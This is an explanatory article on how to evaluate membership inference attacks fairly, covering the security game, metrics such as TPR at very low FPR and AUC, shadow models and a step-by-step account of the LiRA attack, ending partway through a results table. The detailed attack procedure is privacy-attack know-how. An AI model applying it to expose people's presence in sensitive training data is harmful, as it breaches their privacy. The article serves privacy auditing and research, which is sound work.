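# Evaluating membership inference attacks fairly: data splits, evaluation sets and very low false-positive rates

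## Membership inference attacks and the measures used to score them

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record, such as a labeled photograph, a passage of text or a row in a hospital table, was in the data used to train a machine learning model. The attacker usually has the record already but doesn't know whether it was used for training. Records in the training set are called members, all others are non-members, and the model under attack is the target model. Researchers have published many such attacks and tend to compare them by one or two figures for success, which depend a good deal on how the evaluator sets up the test.

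Membership inference is older than its application to neural networks. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, tested whether a given person's DNA was present in a sample pooled from many people. At each of some 500,000 positions where human genomes commonly differ, they took the person's genotype Y, the average M of the pool and the average Pop of a reference population, and computed |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|. The result at one position gives almost no information. But someone in the pool pulls its averages very slightly towards their own genotype everywhere, and over hundreds of thousands of positions the small positive differences add up to a clear signal, even for a person who supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA.

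Many keepers of genetic study data responded by withdrawing their published frequency tables. *Needles in the Haystack* (Braun, Rowe and colleagues, 2009) then pointed out that everybody Homer and colleagues had tested was in either the pool or the reference group. Nobody had measured how often the method flags a person who is in neither, and the expected rate of false alarms came from theory alone. Braun and colleagues tried the method on 200 women who belonged to neither group, with a threshold that should have flagged about 5% of them. It flagged 69%. The scores still separated insiders from outsiders well, so the signal was real, but the test on outsiders showed that the threshold was badly off.

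### Why membership matters

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, extended membership inference to trained models. In their motivating example, a hospital trains a dosing model on patients with a certain disease, so anyone who learns that a person's clinical record was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the similar example of a study of patients with a rare disease.

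Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* that the attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions. They grant that presence in, say, an addiction treatment dataset would be sensitive. But they argue that most training sets are only samples of a population, so a person whose known details match a training record can plausibly say that the record belongs to someone else. If the data covered the whole population, they add, membership would reveal nothing new. The objection seems strongest where the attacker knows a few details about the target and hopes to learn more. It is weaker in the hospital case, where the attacker holds the complete record and only the diagnosis is missing.

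The attack's second use, which is probably the more common one, is to measure how much a model leaks about the people in its training data. Shokri and colleagues reasoned that any useful model reveals something about people, because it captures regularities that hold for the whole population, such as a link between visible traits and a genetic disposition. These regularities apply equally to people who never contributed data. The risk of contributing is therefore whatever the model reveals about members beyond what it reveals about everyone else. An attacker who can tell members from non-members is exploiting that difference, so the attacker's success can be used to measure leakage.

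Membership inference attacks have spread as a way to measure leakage partly because they are convenient. Carlini, Chien and colleagues note in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021; conference version 2022) that the stronger ways of measuring leakage involve planting artificial records in the training data, which means altering the training pipeline. Developers more often run a membership inference attack instead. Regulators now take an interest in the results too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, told them to weigh the scope, quantity and quality of a developer's tests, including membership inference, when the developer claims that a model is anonymous. The Board added that passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

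### The security game

Researchers define success through a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. In the version of Carlini and colleagues it runs like this:

1. The challenger samples a training set from a population of possible records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a member at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, one that is not in the training set.
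3. The challenger hands the record and its correct label to the attacker and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The attacker may query the model, and may also draw further records from the population, before guessing "member" or "non-member".
5. The attacker wins if the guess matches the coin.

The game gives the attacker several advantages that a real attacker would not have. The coin flip makes members and non-members equally likely, the label is correct, and the attacker can sample from the same population the training data came from.

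An earlier version, by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, differs in step 2: on tails, the challenger draws from the whole population without excluding the training set. They worried that, with the exclusion, an attacker could gain from knowing which records were more likely to be in a training set, which has nothing to do with how much the model leaks. Under their rule, a "fresh" record will occasionally be a member, and a correct guess then counts as an error. This hardly ever happens when the population is far larger than the training set. Experimenters mostly follow the exclusion rule anyway, because they take their non-members from records they deliberately kept out of training.

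*DIME* (2026), a paper on attacking image generators, points out that outsiders cannot observe which records a deployed model was trained on. Evaluators therefore train a target model themselves on part of a fixed data pool, so they know whether each record in the pool was used in training.

### A score and a threshold

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on a record. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss on the training records, so members tend to have lower losses than records not used in training.

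Yeom and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs a single query. The attacker computes the loss on a record and calls the record a member if the loss is below the average training loss, which developers often publish.

Nearly every later attack has the same two parts, a membership score and a threshold. The attacker computes the score for each record and says "member" if it is above the threshold. In the loss attack, the score is the loss with its sign reversed, so a higher score points to membership. (*DIME* and some other papers let a low value point to membership, which is harmless as long as the reader notices.) How well the attack can separate members from non-members depends only on the score. The threshold sets how cautious the attacker is. A high threshold produces few accusations, most of them correct if the score is any good, while a low one catches more members but also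 wrongly accuses more non-members.

Raw loss is a flawed signal of membership because some records are easy to classify. Almost any competent model will have a low loss on a sharp, typical photograph of a truck, whether or not the photograph was in its training set.

### Shadow models

Comparing the target model with other models whose training data the attacker knows helps the attacker judge whether its behaviour on a record is unusual. Shokri and colleagues introduced these other models and called them shadow models. The attacker collects data resembling the target's training data, trains several models in the same way as the target, and queries each one on its own training records and on an equal number of records it was not trained on. The attacker labels the outputs "in" or "out", trains one classifier for each class of record to tell the two apart, and applies these classifiers to the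 target model's outputs. Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models for their experiments on small colour images and 10 for those on Texas hospital records. They also showed that an attacker without similar data can sometimes generate substitutes, either from general statistics about the population or by searching for inputs that the target model classifies with high confidence.

In this form, the attacker uses shadow models to learn what members look like in general. Later attacks, such as the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues, use them to test each record separately. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record (IN models) and others without it (OUT models), then checks which group the target model resembles more.

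### The measures, from one table of counts

Suppose an attacker scores an evaluator's 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The invented counts below show how many of these records fall into each of four score bands.

| Membership score | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40 | 1 |
| High | 160 | 49 |
| Middling | 500 | 350 |
| Low | 300 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the attacker sets the threshold so that the top two bands count as members, the attacker makes 250 accusations, of which 200 are right and 50 are wrong.

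Suppose an attacker correctly identifies 200 of 1,000 members and wrongly accuses 50 of 1,000 non-members. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of members that the attacker identifies, here 20%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly accuses, here 5%. Precision is the share of accusations that are correct, here 200 of 250, or 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of members and non-members that the attacker classifies correctly. Here those shares are 20% and 95%, so balanced accuracy is 57.5%, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

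Yeom and colleagues use a measure closely related to balanced accuracy, which they call advantage. It is the TPR minus the FPR, or 15 percentage points here. They also proved a limit on advantage for models trained with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any single record can change the resulting model. This guarantee is usually obtained by adding noise during training, and a smaller value of its parameter ε means stronger protection. No attacker's advantage against such a model can exceed e^ε − 1, which is about 10.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1.

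All these figures belong to one threshold. Moving it gives different ones:

| Bands the attacker calls members | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Precision, equal numbers | Precision, 10% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4% | 0.1% | 52.0% | 97.6% | 81.6% |
| Very high and high | 20% | 5% | 57.5% | 80.0% | 30.8% |
| All but low | 70% | 40% | 65.0% | 63.6% | 16.3% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the attacker labels nothing a member, to (1, 1), where the attacker labels everything a member. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these points. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The AUC is the chance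 that a randomly chosen member has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, counting ties as half.

The "TPR at low FPR" that many recent papers report is one point near the left end of this curve. In the table it is the first row, where the attacker finds 4% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%.

Now change the mix. Keep the 1,000 members but test 9,000 non-members whose scores are spread in the same proportions. The TPR does not move, since it concerns members only, and the FPR does not move, since it concerns non-members only. Everything built from those two stays put as well: the ROC curve, the AUC, balanced accuracy and advantage. Precision falls, as the last column shows, because each non-member band is now nine times as large. With p for the share of members among the records tested (the base rate),

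precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

False positives can greatly weaken the evidence from a positive result. At the best setting in their genetic tests, Braun and colleagues caught 96.3% of members at an FPR of 21%. They calculated that an investigator would need to be 66% sure beforehand that someone was a member for a positive result to make them 90% sure.

Plain accuracy, the share of all records classified correctly, also depends on the mix of members and non-members. At the middle threshold, it rises from 57.5% to 87.5% when non-members outnumber members nine to one, although the attack is no better. An attacker who called every record a non-member would score 90% on that mix.

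### What the evaluator has to fix

The game leaves four matters to whoever runs the experiment.

Evaluations of membership inference attacks differ in how much of the data pool they use to train the target model and how much they hold out as a source of non-members. In one early paper, Yeom and colleagues split their data 75 to 25 for regression and tree models, and into equal halves for neural networks.

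The evaluation set specifies which members and non-members the attacker must classify and how many of each. Shokri and colleagues used equal numbers, so random guessing has an accuracy of 0.5. The number of non-members limits how low a false-positive rate (FPR) an evaluator can measure. With 1,000 non-members, a single false positive gives an FPR of 0.1%.

Shokri and colleagues trained their target model on 10,000 of 197,324 shopping records and drew both the test set and the shadow models' training data from the rest, so their attacker could have far more data than the model's owner had used.

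Recent papers still differ on the false-positive rate (FPR) at which to report the true-positive rate (TPR). *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) uses an FPR of 0.1%, *DIME* uses 1%, and *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) uses 5%. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) adds the share of non-members that the attacker can rule out while missing very few members, for uses where missing a member is the more serious mistake. The choice of FPR matters, since the invented attacker above finds 20% of the members at an FPR of 5% but 4% at 0.1%, with the same scores on the same records.

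## Why accuracy and AUC mislead, and the case for very low false-positive rates

Most early papers on membership inference scored attacks by balanced accuracy or AUC. Carlini and colleagues argued that neither metric shows whether an attacker can identify anyone with confidence. They proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and many later papers do so. Their case depends on judgements about what counts as a privacy breach and which mistakes harm an attacker most.

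One argument for measuring attacks at very low false-positive rates is that an attacker who reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive dataset has succeeded, whatever happens to everyone else. If an attacker can show that 20 particular people took part in an HIV study of 20,000, those 20 have lost their privacy even if the other 19,980 are safe. An attacker whose guesses about all 20,000 are right 51% of the time has learned next to nothing about any of them. Differential privacy theorists start from a similar view. The blog post *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* explains that the standard guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the whole dataset except for one bit about one person, and warns of pitfalls in relaxing it to an average-case guarantee.

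Carlini and colleagues think that false positives usually hurt an attacker more than misses. Their main example is training data extraction, where the attacker uses membership inference to pick out text or images that a model has memorized. Missing a memorized passage makes the extracted set slightly smaller, but accepting a passage that was never in the training data adds junk that looks real. Researchers in many other areas of computer security also design their methods around low false-positive rates.

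Balanced accuracy gives false positives and false negatives the same weight. The AUC is an average over all thresholds. Few attackers would use a threshold that wrongly flags more than half of all non-members, yet the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates above 50% accounts for half of the AUC for a perfect attack and three quarters for random guessing.

### Two attacks with the same accuracy

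Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show how accuracy can mislead. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Attack A's accuracy is 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%, the same as Attack B's.

Now take 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members. The group that Attack A is sure about has about 200 people in it, 100 of them members, and the attacker can name those 100 without a mistake. Someone using Attack B makes 100,000 accusations, of which 50,050 are right and 49,950 are wrong, and can't tell which are which. The only way to make fewer false accusations with Attack B is to drop some accusations at random. The attackers then find the following numbers of members:

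| Non-members wrongly accused | FPR | Members found with Attack A | Members found with Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 101 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 200 | 100 |
| 49,950 | 49.95% | 50,050 | 50,050 |

In the last row, the advantage measure of Yeom and colleagues is 0.1 percentage points for both attacks. The measure suited their purpose of relating privacy risk to overfitting, but it cannot distinguish a serious breach from a useless attack.

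The table also gives some idea of how low the FPR has to be. At 0.001%, Attack A finds a hundred times as many members as guessing would. At 0.1%, it finds only twice as many, because it now finds at least as many members by guessing as it does with certainty. At 1%, it finds only about 10% more than guessing would.

The paper gives the AUC of Attack A as about 51%, which appears to be an error. If the attacker is certain about 0.1% of members and guesses at random on everyone else, the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 50.05%. If the attacker can also rule out the non-members in the known group, the AUC is 1 − 0.999²/2, or about 50.1%. An AUC of 51% would require certainty about 1% of users, ten times as many. The correction strengthens the argument, because it puts the AUC of a very damaging attack even closer to that of random guessing.

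### The loss attack on an ordinary image classifier

The same thing happens with a real attack. Carlini and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common neural network for images, on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They held out another 25,000 as non-members. They used standard techniques to reduce overfitting, and the model reached 92% accuracy on unseen images, 8 percentage points below its accuracy on the training images.

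The loss attack did no better than chance against this model at any FPR below 20%, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found 0% of the members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident, only 48% were members. With about 500 images, the difference from 50% is within chance, so the attack is probably no worse than a coin flip there. Its balanced accuracy was still about 60%, which an evaluator could easily read as a worrying leak.

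At the other end of the scale, the 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members. The loss attack is therefore good at detecting non-members and very poor at detecting members. An attack with the opposite strengths could have the same 60% balanced accuracy but would be far more dangerous.

The asymmetry arises because hardly any members have a high loss after training. The model misclassified about 2,000 of the 25,000 held-out images and almost none of the training images, so a badly misclassified image is almost certainly a non-member. A low loss is much weaker evidence of membership, because easy images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

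Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and recorded the loss on individual images in models that had trained on them and in models that had not. Some images had a low loss either way. Others had a high loss in models that had not trained on them, and how much lower the loss was in models that had varied from image to image.

Suppose that a typical photograph of a truck has a loss of 0.001 whether or not the model was trained on it, and that an odd one has a loss of 0.05 in models trained on it and 3 in models that weren't. If the target model's loss on the odd photograph is 0.05, that is strong evidence of membership. But an attacker who applies one loss threshold to all images ranks the typical photograph as the likelier member because its loss is lower, even though that loss is no evidence either way. LiRA avoids this mistake by testing each record separately.

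Ties may also contribute to the 0% figure. If the computer rounds the loss on many easy images to the same value, no threshold labels just 0.1% of the non-members as members, and any threshold strict enough to stay within that limit labels no images as members.

On CIFAR-100, a similar but harder dataset with 100 classes, the loss attack's balanced accuracy rose to 78%, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was still 0.0%.

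### What a logarithmic ROC plot shows

An ordinary ROC plot barely shows very low false-positive rates. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, everything below an FPR of 0.1% fits into a tenth of a millimetre. The loss attack looks effective on such a plot because its curve runs clearly above the diagonal over most of the width.

Carlini and colleagues therefore plot both axes on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step takes up the same distance. If the horizontal axis runs from 0.001% to 100%, each of its five tenfold steps gets a fifth of the width. Random guessing is still a straight diagonal, because its TPR equals its FPR. The loss attack is at or below the diagonal for more than four fifths of the plot and rises above it only near the right-hand edge. An attack like Attack A would start well above the diagonal on the left and approach it further to the right.

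The logarithmic plot squeezes every FPR from 10% to 100% into the last fifth of its axis, the range that shows how well an attack rules out non-members. It also cannot show an FPR of exactly zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend always publishing the full logarithmic curve, with the TPR at one fixed low FPR as an optional summary. They chose the ROC curve over precision and recall because evaluators often don't know how common members are.

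### Other attacks whose AUC misleads

Carlini and colleagues' retest of eight earlier attacks suggested that this problem is not limited to the loss attack, and later work suggests the same. Evaluators therefore probably can't solve it by dropping the loss attack and keeping the AUC.

*LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who can inspect a model's internal weights. Against AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, the new attack had an AUC of 0.653, while the best earlier attack in the comparison had 0.675. At an FPR of 1%, however, the new attack found 30.5% of the members and the earlier one found 1.6%. An attacker who found 30.5% of members at that FPR and guessed on everybody else would have an AUC of about 0.65. So the new attack looks much like Attack A with a far larger group of exposed people, yet ranking by AUC would put it behind an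 attack that barely beats guessing at the same FPR. The effect depended heavily on the model. Against a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the new attack was no better than the others by either measure.

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, compared two attacks with the same AUC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10. At an FPR of 0.01%, their own attack identified 2.76% of the members and the other identified 0.11%. The weaker attack uses the size of a record's gradient, which measures how much the record would change the model's weights if training continued. The researchers had mixed images from other collections into the non-members, and the model had low confidence on them. They think this made the weaker attack look competitive, because an attacker can raise the AUC by ruling out unfamiliar images without identifying any members.

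The choice of metric can also change which model looks most vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues attacked models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. AUC increased with the gap between training and test accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 models, which had the smallest gap, looked safest. At low FPRs, however, they were easier to attack than the ImageNet models.

### When missing a member is the worse mistake

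The claim that false accusations matter most applies to attackers who want to expose or extract training data. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* describes others who prefer false alarms to misses, such as a copyright owner who wants to find every work of theirs that a developer used, or a developer who wants to catch every unauthorized record while cleaning a training set. For them, the framework fixes the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of members the attacker misses, at 0.1% and reports the true-negative rate (TNR), the share of non-members the attacker correctly rules out. Guessing gives a TNR of 0.1% at that setting.

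The paper tested a confidence attack, which is close to the loss attack but has a separate threshold for each class, and LiRA on the same CIFAR-10 model:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TNR at 0.1% FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 66.2% | 0.36% | 17.1% |
| LiRA | 59.2% | 1.38% | 0.74% |

LiRA is the better choice here for identifying members, but the confidence attack is far better for identifying non-members. That strength gives the confidence attack higher balanced accuracy, which agrees with what Carlini and colleagues saw in the loss attack.

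The objection seems right within its scope, but it does little to weaken the case for measuring privacy risk at low FPRs. A patient whose record is in a training set is not harmed when an attacker correctly infers that someone else's record is not. The framework itself keeps TPR at low FPR as its primary measure for privacy audits.

The screening uses also have limits. With 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, the confidence attack would let a copyright owner discard 855 non-members while losing 5 members. That leaves 4,145 non-members among the 9,140 remaining records. The owner still has to check these records in some other way before accusing anyone, and at that stage false accusations matter again. The same attack rules out more non-members when the model overfits more, and on CIFAR-100 it ruled out 60.7% of them. A developer cleaning a dataset accuses nobody and may not mind deleting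 too much, so this is probably the clearest case for reporting the TNR at low FNR.

### Which false-positive rate to report

The TPR at one FPR is a single point on the ROC curve, and a different point may favour a different attack. *Res-MIA* (2026) defends the AUC partly because attackers in different settings will use different thresholds, and the AUC does not depend on any of them. The paper also reports the FPR at which the attacker finds 80% of the members.

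Not every threshold deserves equal weight, even though attackers use different ones. Fixing the TPR at 80% doesn't help to find a dangerous attack either. Attack A and Attack B would both have an FPR of about 80% there, because finding most members requires going far beyond the few who are easy to identify. Carlini and colleagues similarly criticize earlier papers whose precision and recall figures corresponded to FPRs between 3% and 40%.

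Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to some low FPR, a compromise between a single point and the whole curve. Taub and colleagues stop at an FPR of 1% and argue that the result is more stable than the TPR at one point. The largest possible area up to 1% is 0.01, and guessing gives 0.00005. Dividing the area by 0.01 gives the average TPR over the range. For their attack on AlexNet and CIFAR-100, the area is 0.0017, an average TPR of 17%, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

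*Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) also reports a truncated AUC as a middle ground. It studies attackers who have no data from some of the target model's training classes. At low FPRs, a method that predicts a separate threshold for each record performed best on every dataset. By full AUC, the results were inconclusive, and another attack did better on CIFAR-10.

Partial AUC still requires the evaluator to choose a maximum false-positive rate. It also gives more weight to the upper end of the range, because nine tenths of the width between 0 and 1% lies above 0.1%. An attack that is excellent at 0.01% and ordinary at 1% would therefore gain little. The logarithmic ROC curve seems a better answer to the objection that the cutoff is arbitrary, since readers can see every threshold and judge which ones matter. Partial AUC is more useful when someone needs a single number,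 for instance to choose between settings of an attack, which is how Taub and colleagues used it.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey, advises reporting the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1% alongside the AUC if the evaluation set is large enough, and adds that no single measure is sufficient. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* also accepts precision at a fixed recall, but considers it infeasible in most cases and uses the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% instead. The size of the evaluation set can limit how low an FPR is usable. Taub and colleagues had 10,000 non-members and did not trust TPRs at FPRs below 0.1%, where one extra false positive can change the TPR substantially.

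### When the attacker tests only a few people

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, accept that low FPRs matter, but mainly when an evaluator tests a large number of non-members, as in reconstruction. There the attacker generates an enormous number of candidate records and uses membership inference to filter out those that were never in the training data. With a billion non-member candidates, an FPR of 0.1% would leave a million false positives. On this view, an attacker who has only one person's record to test has less need for a very low FPR.

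An attacker needs a low FPR to be confident that a particular person is a member. Suppose the attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the person is a member or a non-member. After a positive result, the odds that the person is a member are the TPR divided by the FPR, so being 99% sure requires a ratio of at least 99. The TPR cannot exceed 100%, so the FPR has to be about 1% or lower even if the attack finds every member, and about 0.1% or lower if it finds one in ten. The loss attack on CIFAR-10 has a ratio of no more than 1 at every FPR below 20%. Above 20%, the ratio cannot reach 5, so the attacker could never be more than 83% sure that someone is a member.

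This reasoning also gives a less arbitrary way to choose an FPR, based on how certain the attacker wants to be and what share of members the attack finds. Starting from even odds, an attacker who wants 95% certainty could accept an FPR of about 0.5% if the attack finds one member in ten. *DIME* justifies its use of 1% with the same concern, that an attacker should be able to defend each claim individually, but 1% gives 99% certainty only if the attack finds almost every member. Real attackers usually start from much worse than even odds, so Jebreel and colleagues consider a low FPR insufficient by itself and also require a precision of at least 95%.

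Zarifzadeh and colleagues raise a valid concern about using membership inference to filter candidates in reconstruction attacks. Most of the candidates look unlike the training data, so an FPR measured on ordinary held-out photographs, even a low one, may be a poor guide to how well the filter works. They still evaluate their own attack strictly, defining leakage as the entire ROC curve and reporting results down to an FPR of zero.

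## What the protocol of Carlini et al. (2022) prescribes

Carlini et al. (2022) make only a few recommendations, although evaluators often cite the paper as the authority for a whole experimental set-up. They recommend plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes and, optionally, reporting the TPR at one low FPR. They also ask anyone who measures privacy with membership inference to use a strong attack, even if it is slow. Finally, they suggest dropping the shopping and hospital datasets of Shokri and colleagues, which they consider too simple to yield general lessons.

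Most of the rest of the protocol describes what the researchers did. They trained the target model on half of the data pool and used the other half as non-members. They drew the shadow models' training sets from the same pool, so the attacker's data partly overlapped with the target's. They call this overlap "a strong assumption" and say they made it mainly because some of their datasets are small. They give no such reason for splitting the pool in half.

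### The procedure

LiRA compares two hypotheses about the target model, that its developer trained it with the record in question or without it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, the best test at any fixed FPR works out how probable the observation is under each hypothesis and puts a threshold on the ratio. Ideally the observation would be the whole model, but nobody can calculate the probability of ending up with a particular set of millions of weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore reduce the model to its output on the record. They proceed as follows:

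1. Train N shadow models on random halves of the data pool, so that each record is in the training sets of exactly N/2 of them. They used N = 256, or 64 for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs. With 256 models, every record has 128 IN models and 128 OUT models.
2. Query each shadow model on the record, take the probability p that it gives to the correct label, and convert it to φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). This is called logit scaling.
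3. Calculate the mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ of the values from the IN models, and the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of those from the OUT models.
4. Query the target model on the record and convert its probability in the same way to get a value c. The membership score is Λ = g(c; μ₁, σ₁) / g(c; μ₀, σ₀), where g(c; μ, σ) = exp(−(c − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) is the height at c of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with that mean and standard deviation.
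5. Score all members and non-members this way, and find the threshold that gives the highest TPR at the chosen FPR.
6. Repeat the attack ten times and report the results across all ten. Carlini and colleagues skipped the repetitions for ImageNet.

The attack reuses the same shadow models for every record, which makes it practical. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another takes about 26 hours, and the attacker can then score all 50,000 images in the pool.

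The protocol uses logit scaling because probabilities do not follow a Gaussian distribution. They cannot go below 0 or above 1, and for most images they pile up near one end. Logit scaling stretches both ends, mapping 0.5 to 0, 0.99 to 4.6 and 0.999 to 6.9. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the scaled values were roughly Gaussian, while the raw probabilities and the losses were not.

A computer may round a very confident model's p to exactly 1, which makes 1 − p zero. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by computing 1 − p as the sum of the wrong labels' probabilities, so the attacker needs the model's full output, not just the probability of one label. The variants they tried all had an AUC between 68% and 72%, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude.

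The Gaussian assumption lets the attacker estimate the probability of events too rare to observe. With 128 OUT models, an attacker has 128 examples of how a model behaves without the record, too few to measure directly what happens once in 1,000 cases. An attack by Ye and colleagues (2021) that relies on the observed losses alone cannot aim for an FPR below 1/N, or about 0.4% with 256 models. Fitting a curve lets the attacker extrapolate to lower FPRs, but the quality of the test then depends on the fit. As Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, the likelihood ratio may no longer be the best test if the true distribution is not Gaussian.

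Developers usually train image models on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image, so Carlini and colleagues have the attacker query the models on such copies too. For CIFAR-10, they used 18 versions of each image and fitted an 18-dimensional Gaussian with the same variance in each dimension and no correlation between dimensions.

The attacker also has to imitate the target's training procedure. Carlini and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker guesses it wrong. Choosing the wrong flips and shifts weakened the attack most, while using the wrong optimizer made little difference. Using a similar but not identical architecture also had a small effect. Against a ResNet-34 that another developer had trained, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 5% to 4% when the shadow models were smaller or larger ResNets.

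For step 5, *DIME* defines the TPR at a given FPR as the highest TPR of any threshold whose FPR does not exceed the limit. With 25,000 non-members and a limit of 0.1%, an evaluator sorts the non-members by score and sets the threshold at the 26th-highest score, so that 25 of them exceed it. A real attacker, who doesn't know which records are non-members, would have to choose the threshold in some other way.

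### One score worked out

The odd one of the two invented truck photographs had a loss of 0.05 in models trained on it and 3 in models that weren't, which logit scaling turns into about 3 and −3. Suppose these are the means, with standard deviations of 1 for the IN models and 2 for the OUT models, and that the target model gives the photograph's correct label a probability of 88%, so c = 2.

At c = 2, the IN curve's height is 0.242 and the OUT curve's is 0.00876, so the score is 0.242 / 0.00876 = 27.6. An attacker who began with even odds and trusted both curves would be 96.5% sure that the photograph is a member.

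| | Odd photograph | Typical photograph |
|---|---|---|
| IN models, mean and standard deviation | 3 and 1 | 7.0 and 1 |
| OUT models, mean and standard deviation | −3 and 2 | 6.8 and 1 |
| Target model's output c | 2 | 6.9 |
| Target model's loss | 0.127 | 0.001 |
| LiRA score Λ | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| Offline score | 0.994 | 0.540 |

The typical photograph has a far lower loss, but its LiRA score is only 1, which means that the target's output is equally probable whether or not the photograph was in the training set. No plausible output from the target would change the score much, because the two curves nearly coincide.

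### The offline variant

To train IN models, the attacker must know which records to test before training begins. An attacker who receives a new name next week would have to train another batch of models. Carlini and colleagues call this version of the attack online, and they also propose an offline version for which the attacker trains only OUT models, ahead of time. Without IN models there is no numerator for the ratio, so the attacker instead asks how unusual the target's output would be for a non-member:

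offline score = 1 − Pr[Z > c], where Z is Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.

For the odd photograph, c = 2 is 2.5 standard deviations above the OUT mean. Only about 0.6% of models trained without the photograph would be at least this confident, which gives the score of 0.994 in the table.

The offline attack loses some information. If the OUT curve is right, the offline scores of non-members are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an FPR of 0.1% requires a threshold of 0.999. The unusual photograph scores below this threshold, and to reach it the target model would have had to give the correct label a probability of about 96%. The offline attacker doesn't know that a value of 2 is quite ordinary for models trained on this photograph. The offline attack's false positives also fall evenly on all records, whereas the online attacker rarely flags typical records, for which membership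 hardly changes the output.

Carlini and colleagues found that, at an FPR of 0.1%, the offline attack's TPR was at most 20% lower than that of the online attack with the same number of shadow models. Later tests showed a much larger difference. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 256 shadow models and measured TPRs of 10.3% online and 3.3% offline on CIFAR-10, and 15.8% online and 6.0% offline on CIFAR-100. In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) reported 3.3% online and 1.3% offline on CIFAR-10 at the stricter FPR of 0.01%.

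It is not clear why the results differ so much. The architectures and training recipes differed, and the CIFAR-100 models of Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues were more accurate on unseen images than the original ones (69% against 60%). An evaluator who has only enough compute for the offline version probably shouldn't assume that it comes within 20% of the online one.

### Earlier attacks under the same conditions

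Carlini and colleagues ran eight earlier attacks on the same data, with the same 256 shadow models for the attacks that needed them. The one by Jayaraman and colleagues (2021) adds random noise to a record many times and measures how the loss changes. Song and Mittal (2021) use a modified measure of the model's uncertainty with a separate threshold for each class. Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) give each record its own loss threshold, roughly midway between its average loss in IN and OUT models, while Watson and colleagues (2021) use only the OUT average. Long and colleagues (2020) test only unusual records, in this comparison the 10% furthest from their nearest neighbour, and make no confident guesses about the others.

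| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (loss attack) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
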